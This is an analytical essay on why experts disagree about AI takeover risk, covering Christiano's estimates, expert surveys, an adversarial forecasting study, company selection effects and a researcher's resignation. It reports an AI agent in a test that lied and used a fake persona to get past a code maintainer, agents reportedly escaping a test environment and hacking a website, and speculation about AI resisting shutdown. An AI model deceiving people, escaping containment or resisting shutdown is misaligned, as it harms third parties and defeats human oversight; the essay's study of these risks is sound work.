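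He changed his mind partly because of new evidence about capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. But his fear also rests on two beliefs about control.

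One fear is that training may produce the wrong goals. A model learns to get a high score, which isn't the same as learning to help people. In Toronto he described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that a human maintainer stood in the agent's way, so it lied and used a fake persona to argue that the request was reasonable. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while improving themselves.

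The other belief is that companies aren't ready to stop. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company slowed down because its models were behaving dangerously, a rival country could steal the models or methods and get ahead. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly up to a year. He acknowledged that few people share this view and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

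### When a short timeline means a higher p(doom)

Christiano's one-year figures show how a timeline and a view about control combine:

P(takeover within a year) = P(superintelligence within a year) × P(takeover, if superintelligence arrives)

This assumes that only a superintelligence could take over, and that it would do so quickly. At full speed, he puts the first probability on the right at about a third. For the result to be significantly more than 10%, the second probability must be significantly more than 30%. Someone who accepts his timeline but thinks a superintelligence would have only a 1% chance of escaping control should put the risk at about 0.3%. LeCun, who thinks companies are building the wrong kind of system, would put the first probability near zero, so his estimate of the second would make little difference to the result.

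Estimating the risk of disaster by a fixed date exaggerates the effect of timelines. If two people both think AGI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, but one expects it in 2029 and the other in 2060, only the first will report a high risk of disaster by 2030. Comparisons should use the risk over all time, which a short timeline affects only under certain conditions.

Suppose AGI will definitely arrive, either early (by 2030) or late (after 2045). Let q be the chance that it arrives early, and let *e* and *l* be the chances of catastrophe in the early and late cases. Then:

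p(doom) = q × e + (1 − q) × l

Two people who agree about *e* and *l* but have different values of q will differ in their p(doom) by the difference in q multiplied by (e − l). If *e* and *l* are equal, the timeline makes no difference. In this table, which uses invented numbers, Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will come early and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance:

| Shared belief about control | e | l | Ann's p(doom) | Ben's p(doom) |
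|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is easy | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Control is hard, and extra years of preparation help | 40% | 10% | 34% | 16% |
| Control is hard, and extra years don't help | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

So a short timeline raises p(doom) only for someone who thinks control will be hard and people need time to prepare for it. Christiano believes both. MIRI also belongs mostly in the middle row, because its argument concerns superintelligence built with roughly today's understanding, and it argues that an aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. People would have to use the extra years well, though, because fifteen years in which nobody worked on the problem would leave *l* as high as *e*.

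A short timeline can also make someone less afraid of catastrophe. If they think a delay would let a less careful developer take the lead, they may consider it more dangerous for advanced AI to arrive late than early. Some arguments against slowing down rely on this belief.

### Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) asked experts about their objections to AI safety, their familiarity with its ideas and their wishes for the future, then looked for correlations. Most surveys ask experts what they believe without testing what correlates with those beliefs. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

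Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. To qualify, a person needed a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or a published paper. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

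Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These seven bear on timelines and danger:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
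| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

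The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Nine per cent of 111 would be ten people, and every mean in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Since most came through one fellowship, their answers are little evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

#### Tools and agents

Field describes two worldviews, each made up of answers that tended to go together. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to say that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

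These correlations show that the beliefs are related, but they do not show that experts fall into two distinct groups. Several averages are close to 3, the neutral answer, and a respondent could easily agree with one statement from each worldview. More than three quarters of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including some who also thought people overstated those risks.

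#### Wanted and expected timelines

One of Field's strongest findings is that "timelines" correlate with views about risk, but "timelines" here means when respondents thought we *should* build AGI, not when they expected it to arrive. They could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible" or "as fast as possible". People who favoured building AGI soon tended to agree that we can always switch AI off (a mean of 3.4), while those who would never build it disagreed (1.8).

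Unsurprisingly, people who fear a technology want it later. The finding doesn't show when either group expects AGI, and people may expect it much sooner or later than they want it. Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year and wants companies to slow down. Someone who holds the "tool" view could want AGI as fast as possible but not expect it until 2070.

The statement closest to an expected timeline is that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 42% agreed with it. But it combines a date with a judgment about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 and thinks we should start preparing now would disagree with it, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2028 and isn't afraid. The 42% therefore can't be read as the share of experts with long timelines. The statement also correlates with other statements about danger partly because it is itself about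 danger.

#### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, for which the figures were 23% and 58%. Respondents were much more familiar with the general problem of alignment, or making AI pursue what people want. 47% knew it well or fairly well, and 33% had at most heard of it.

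People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who weren't. The seven safety researchers don't account for all of this difference. Their mean response was 1.29, so none of them can have agreed with the statement. Even if all seven were among the roughly 25 people who knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% only to a little over 20%.

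Field suggests that scepticism about risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The correlation also can't establish Field's explanation, because worry may lead people to read about AI safety rather than the reverse, and colleagues or a general outlook could produce both the worry and the familiarity.

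People can also have considered an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is much of what the idea predicts. About four in ten were unfamiliar with two standard machine learning terms, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, but that doesn't show that they didn't understand their own field.

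The survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on why AI might escape control and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents were slightly more concerned on average afterwards, but Field found no significant effect, and results were similar across the texts. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. But if ignorance were the main reason people were unconcerned, a good explanation would probably have raised their concern more.

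### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much stronger treatment in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were all experts, whom the institute found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

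They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result:

| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
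| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The definition covered only human extinction or an almost complete collapse of the world's population or economy lasting at least a million years. It wouldn't include an AI takeover of the kind Christiano describes, in which billions of people survive without any say in their future.

Even the small change in forecasts had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

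#### What would change their minds

The groups then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would shift people's forecasts for 2100. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

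Rosenberg and colleagues use two hypothetical people to illustrate how informative the better questions were. Each thinks the event in question has a 20% chance of happening. The concerned person starts with a 25% estimate of the risk of catastrophe and would move to about 6% or 30%, depending on the answer. The sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% or 0.4%. Those changes are large relative to their starting estimates, but the two would still be far apart.

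The groups also needed different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power, and were unimpressed by theoretical arguments with many steps. The Claude agent that deceived a software maintainer in 2026 is the sort of demonstration the sceptics asked for, although its behaviour was far less serious than an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown.

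Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities were not strong cruxes. If that still holds, much of the argument over benchmarks and productivity could be settled without changing what people think about extinction. It may hold less well now, because Christiano cited recent mathematical results as a reason for becoming more worried. However, he was already worried about control, so better capabilities made a danger he already believed in seem closer.

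#### The same technology, different centuries

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. If we assume that only such AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost the entire gap comes from what they thought would happen after AI reached that level.

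They did disagree about when AI would later displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy (an average well-being below 4 out of 10). The sceptics spread this risk fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. The sceptics' forecast is the fullest version of the "not soon but dangerous" view. But the thousand-year question used a different list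 of outcomes as well as a different period, so some of the agreement may be about misery or a smaller population rather than extinction.

The sceptics took even their own low estimates of the risk seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one of them wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 25% chance of disaster and a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

### From intelligence explosion to catastrophe

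The fear that powerful AI will end in disaster often relies on a chain of three events: AI improves itself in an intelligence explosion, the explosion produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence has goals that are lethal to us. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argued that nobody had observed any of the three and that the chain therefore deserved little credence. It also called the chain an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the power of a few companies. That may be a good reason to pay more attention to those problems, but it has no bearing on whether the three events will happen.

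#### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and El Louadi writes that the sixty years since have produced "exactly zero instances". By El Louadi's account, attempts at self-improvement gave small gains for a cycle or two and then stalled. Humans devised every major design advance from 2023 to 2025 and still chose the goals, data and search methods.

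El Louadi adds two graphs. The first shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated its line from the growth in computing power, not from measurements of how models performed. The formula assumes smooth improvement, so the graph could not have shown an acceleration caused by AI. The second shows that annual spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is poor evidence of diminishing returns, because gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

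The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weaker evidence than they sound. Good's argument was about a machine that could design machines better than people can. Until such a machine exists, believers and sceptics both expect no explosion, so the lack of one so far can't favour either side by much.

This link has changed the most since then. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) sees enough signs that OpenAI and Anthropic are "on the cusp" of recursive self-improvement to take an imminent explosion very seriously. El Louadi could fairly answer that people still run the process and that a speed-up isn't a sustained explosion, but there is now something to observe.

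#### Superintelligence

El Louadi describes the models of 2025 as narrow and their fabrications, biases and flattery of users as ordinary engineering problems. "Narrow" was already a strange word for systems that could write code, translate and pass professional exams, and the hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano cited make it stranger. However, nobody has built a system that is much better than the best humans at nearly everything, so this link remains a prediction.

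*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes the period beyond AGI as shifting from a topic of philosophical speculation to one of research and governance. It discusses four routes to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. If any of the first three could work alone, refuting the intelligence explosion, which depends on recursive self-improvement, would not be enough to refute the argument that AGI leads to superintelligence.

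#### Lethal misalignment

El Louadi thinks flattery counts against the theory of dangerous goals, because it shows too much deference to people rather than a cold pursuit of power. But Christiano's account of training suggests that a model that learned to get high scores from human raters would flatter them whether or not it cared about them, so flattery fits both views. El Louadi also says that catastrophic failure rates have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but cites no measurements.

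The GitHub incident weakens the claim that models show no sign of pursuing a task against people's wishes. The agent treated a person as an obstacle and used deception to get past them. But it was trying to complete a task its testers had given it, and it killed nobody. The incident is evidence that training can produce systems that will deceive people, which Christiano's argument requires. It is much weaker evidence that such systems would try to take over, or that developers couldn't correct the behaviour in time.

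## How researchers and commentators come to their positions

Two researchers can study the same test results and safety incidents and still have different timelines and fears. Each side often attributes the other's views to where its members work, what they stand to gain, which AI tools they use, or what they already believed about technology.

### Who goes to work at AI companies

In March 2025, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that AGI was close, while 76% of respondents to the AAAI's survey, mostly academics, doubted that scaling up current methods would produce it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge research programme on the future of AI, suggested that the gap may reflect how people choose careers. He told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that someone "very optimistic about how powerful the present techniques are" is more likely to join a company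 investing heavily in them.

Selection of this kind can produce a wide gap in opinion without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that one in five AI researchers expects AGI soon, and that these researchers are four times as likely as the others to work at an AI company. Half of the researchers at AI companies will then expect AGI soon, compared with a fifth of all AI researchers.

Selection can also affect who counts as an expert. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom cited expert surveys to argue that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that about 68% of the respondents to one such survey came from conferences the pollsters ran themselves.

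Different AI companies also attract different people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), built their company around the fear that AI could end humanity. The company presumably appealed to people who found AI powerful and frightening. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both companies, wrote in September 2026 that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understood them well.

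However, Ó hÉigeartaigh offered selection only as a possibility, and people may also change their views after they join. To separate these two effects, someone would have to ask the same researchers for their timelines before they took the job and again a few years later, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

Some well-known people don't fit the pattern of optimists choosing to work at AI companies. LeCun ran AI research at Meta for years without coming to believe that LLMs would lead to AGI. Hinton had thought general AI was decades away but revised that estimate while working at Google, so selection can't explain his change of mind. We also can't infer from selection which group is right. The optimists may have joined the companies because they understood the methods better, or the academics may have stayed away because they saw the limits more clearly.

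### Hype, alarm and money

Many sceptics suspect that company leaders exaggerate because they profit from it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks warnings serve the same purpose as boasts, because an executive who calls the technology terribly dangerous and claims to be the only one who can be trusted with it makes everyone else dependent on that executive's company.

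Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, extend this criticism to the term "AGI". They argue that it has no precise meaning, and that people define it to suit their finances or a fringe ideology. In their view, people use it to evoke something with awesome power, as they used "AI" before marketing wore that word out. Hanna and Bender are most concerned about what happens when powerful people take the idea seriously:

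- Officials and executives credit programs that predict words with the ability to solve social problems. California's governor has proposed using AI against traffic and homelessness, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that AGI will solve climate change.
- Promises of future abundance become a cover for abandoning existing obligations. Altman, for example, has proposed giving everyone a share of access to AGI, a variation on universal basic income.
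- Governments spend public money and give up oversight. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI motivated Stargate, a vast AI infrastructure project, and helped to motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had passed.

They see the hope of paradise and the fear of extinction as two versions of the same belief in a "robot god". Whenever someone promises or threatens AGI, they advise asking which social or political problems that person wants to paper over.

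This is a good argument about how people use the term "AGI". A politician who expects AI to end homelessness has an excuse to put off building homes, whether or not AGI ever arrives. It is much weaker as an argument about what AI can do, because the vagueness of the term doesn't make a model's abilities any less real. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words, but a model that produces text one token at a time has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

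Accelerationists question the motives of people who warn about AI. Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, divides them into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". By opportunists he means chief executives who want regulation because it would create a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a small one. But the charge of self-interest doesn't fit Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the risks.

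The accusers have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies that strict rules might hurt. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, in their article. LeCun's company stands to gain if LLMs fall short of expectations.

#### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

A speaker's motive affects how strongly their statement counts as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI is close, and then a chief executive announces that it is. If the executive would have said so 90% of the time whether or not it was true, you have learned nothing, and your estimate should stay at 30%. If the executive would have said so 90% of the time when it was true but only 30% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 56%. Your estimate shouldn't fall below 30% in either case, because an incentive to make a claim can make the testimony uninformative but doesn't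 turn it into evidence against the claim.

Motives matter even less when other people can check the claim. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer checked the proof, so readers don't have to take the company's word for it.

Incentive explanations are also hard to test if they cover everything a company might say. If both confidence and fear help sell AI, no statement by an executive could count against the explanation. It is more informative to look at people who lose something by speaking out. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company went public. That makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise the company's value.

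Fear may no longer be good marketing either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) described AI companies as in "full panic" because they believed the public disliked AI. But investors may react differently. By late November, Anthropic was a public company worth more than $1 trillion, despite the publicity about its researchers' fears.

### Free chatbots and paid agents

Another explanation is that people have used different AI systems. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in April 2026 of a growing gap in people's understanding of AI's capabilities. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the previous year and still judged AI by it. In his example, quoted in Willison (2026), people share videos for laughs of OpenAI's free voice mode fumbling simple questions, while the company's best paid coding agent can spend an hour coherently restructuring a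 program. Willison adds that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which isn't obvious to users, who expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to.

Even people who pay for the best model can disagree about how capable it is. Karpathy describes the models' abilities as "peaky", meaning concentrated in highly technical areas, in a passage that howieserious reposted with a Chinese commentary. He gives the familiar reason that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is easier for programs than for essays. A programmer and a novelist who both pay $200 a month may therefore form very different opinions of the same model, and each may be right about their own work.

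Karpathy's own experience supports his argument. In October 2025 he said that AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what agents could do (Fortune, 2025). By his account, agents improved so much that December that he went from writing most of his code himself to delegating it. He already had expertise and access, so better tools probably changed his opinion of present AI. But we can't tell from his new way of working whether he also changed his date for AGI.

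Heavy use can mislead people too. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Someone who spends all day on the tasks AI does best may also overestimate how well it does everything else.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

The most detailed data on this gap come from Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of the company's employees mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*). Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, regardless of whether anyone would use it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

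The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They differed on how much it would improve by 2030, and on how much time it saves:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% said yes | 91% said yes |
| What share of your working hours could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average | 75% on average |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% of workers said yes | More than half said yes |
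| Does AI cut the time a suitable task takes by three quarters or more? | 26% of those who use AI at work said yes | 59% said yes |

The researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to estimate how fast the American economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median estimate was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

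In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. 박정환's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market.

#### What the 91% can and cannot show

The public's 39% excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of respondents, depending on the question. If 21% had no opinion about Nobel-level discoveries, only 31% of all those asked said yes. Even if everyone who was unsure had said yes, the total would have been 52%, still far below 91%. The gap therefore remains however these answers are counted, although the public sample came from an opt-in online panel and the 91% describes only the employees who answered.

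The survey doesn't fit the simplest version of the exposure explanation. If the public were judging AI by old, free chatbots, they should have rated its present abilities much lower than Anthropic's staff did. But exposure might matter in another way. Employees have watched successive models improve, sometimes before release, and may expect that pace to continue. They also work with AI constantly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

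An earlier survey by the company about people's use of AI, for its June *Economic Index* report, found almost the opposite pattern (Anthropic, 2026). People in occupations more exposed to AI said it could already do more of their work, but they expected about the same increase over the next year as everyone else. The two results can both be right, because the earlier survey compared occupations, whereas the August one compared a single company's staff with the public. But the earlier result suggests that working in a job AI can do doesn't by itself make people expect faster progress.

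Anthropic's role makes the 91% hard to interpret. Its employees chose to work there, many presumably own shares, and they use its best models every day. Each of these would lead us to expect high forecasts, so we can't tell from the survey which is responsible. The company also wrote the questions, polled its own staff and built the economic model, then published the results shortly before selling shares to the public. Sacher and colleagues stress that the employees' answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts.

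Experts elsewhere also differ from the public. Stanford HAI's annual report on AI (2026) found that 73% of experts but only 23% of the American public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. That question is about whether AI will be good for people, not how capable it will be, so the finding doesn't confirm Anthropic's result.

The public's expectations may also be changing. When the pollsters repeated their questions in late September, the share of respondents who expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Coxon had resigned, but the survey can't show whether either event caused the increase.

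### Beliefs about the history of technology

Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, argue that much of the dispute is less about AI than about how technology develops over time. They set aside whether AGI would be good or bad and ask only whether it would transform society. "Transformationalists" believe that it will, and "skeptics" doubt that AI can live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak version:

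| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (the inventor Ray Kurzweil) | It is likely, if certain conditions hold (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Long-run prediction is possible, but growth will level off (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that they think science can't settle. One is whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and whether we could tell if it was. Someone who agrees with Searle that intelligence may depend on biology won't expect more computing power to produce it. But many forecasts avoid this problem. For example, a prediction that AI will be able to do most office jobs can come true whether or not anyone calls the AI intelligent.

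People also differ over how far ahead it makes sense to predict. Kurzweil traces a single trend from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, while the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. The difficulty of predicting far ahead is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's trend, but it is a weaker objection to Lifland and his colleagues, who use a few years of data to predict the next few years.

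The remaining question is whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini describe it as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly before it levels off, but new technologies keep starting steeper curves, so overall progress is exponential. Modis thinks the overall trend is also an S-curve. Economists have estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, as new ideas become harder to find, which supports the sceptics.

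The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart early on. On the standard S-curve, a technology at 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the exponential curve it seemed to be following, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below. By the time the difference is obvious, much of the growth is over. Forecasts based on either curve can be badly wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but it has since passed 90% in the United States.

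Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the harder case to make, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. But a sceptic who is confident that AI won't transform society also needs answers, such as a reason to think bottlenecks will prevent it. Fisher and Severini also worked from published arguments, which can show what assumptions a position requires but not whether its supporters held them before adopting it.

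In the eight-week debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised, the two groups reasoned from different historical precedents and barely changed each other's views, which is better evidence that starting points matter. Temperament may contribute too. Hinton has called the difference between optimists and pessimists a matter of mood, and attributed his own concern partly to being "mildly depressed".

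Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI can help bring it about. If enough companies and governments think someone will inevitably build it, each has a reason to race to be first.

### How Jacob Coxon's resignation spread

Coxon described such a race when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that this was not a marketing stunt and that many executives sounded calmer in public than in private. According to him, people at Anthropic kept building AI because they believed nobody else would do it responsibly.

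Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". Amodei, the chief executive, mostly sided with Coxon but set out how Anthropic would go on building AI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). These replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because Anthropic attracts worried researchers and those who endorsed Coxon had seen much the same evidence as he had.

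Newspapers abroad picked up the story within a day. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. Politicians soon responded. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

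Some details changed as people repeated the claims. Forlini and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, both report that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. But paddo summarized this as more than 10% "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. The headline on Forlini's article presents the claim that AI could kill us all by 2030 as Coxon's own, but Coxon's post attributed that belief to the people building AI.

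#### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but far fewer people saw them:

| Resignation | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | 169 million in five days |

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The letter didn't provoke a comparable political response, so neither seniority nor numbers explain Coxon's reach.

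Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Public opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September, 64% of respondents to one survey opposed building them rapidly. Forlini adds that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI getting out of control.

Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look wider than it is. The 169 million views Coxon received therefore don't make his warning more credible than Leike's.

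Some journalists thought the posts needed more evidence. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and said he hadn't documented specific negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that Coxon revealed nothing new about either company's practices. Forlini complained that Coxon didn't tell the public what to do. Her complaint is slightly unfair, since he mentioned agreements between American companies to slow down and a possible temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. But the critics are right that he gave outsiders little they could check.

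The posts' success suggests that the public pays most attention to short, confident warnings from insiders who have given something up, especially when people are already anxious, and that these warnings don't need detailed evidence to be noticed. Researchers on either side who want to be heard therefore have a reason to sound more certain than the evidence allows.

### Harassment of critics

Some critics of AI have received abuse. The day after Coxon's posts, Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, reported growing online attacks on the work and character of Bender and fellow researchers Olivia Guest, Timnit Gebru and Iris van Rooij. Monroe describes some of the attacks as misogynistic and links the increase to the claims that GPT-6 Astra had brought AGI. The post contains no figures on how much the abuse has grown and no evidence for Monroe's claim that companies organised part of it.

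Abuse can affect which opinions the public hears, though it doesn't show whether those opinions are right. If sceptical researchers stop posting to avoid abuse, people who follow the debate online will think experts agree about AGI more than they do.

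## How well each side's past predictions have held up

People's past predictions are a better guide to whether they are right than why they hold their views, provided that the predictions were clear and their deadlines have passed. People who expected rapid progress have predicted AI's test results better than the sceptics have, but they have also made bad mistakes about jobs, politics and the date of AGI.

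### The Brier score and the 2022 tournament

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

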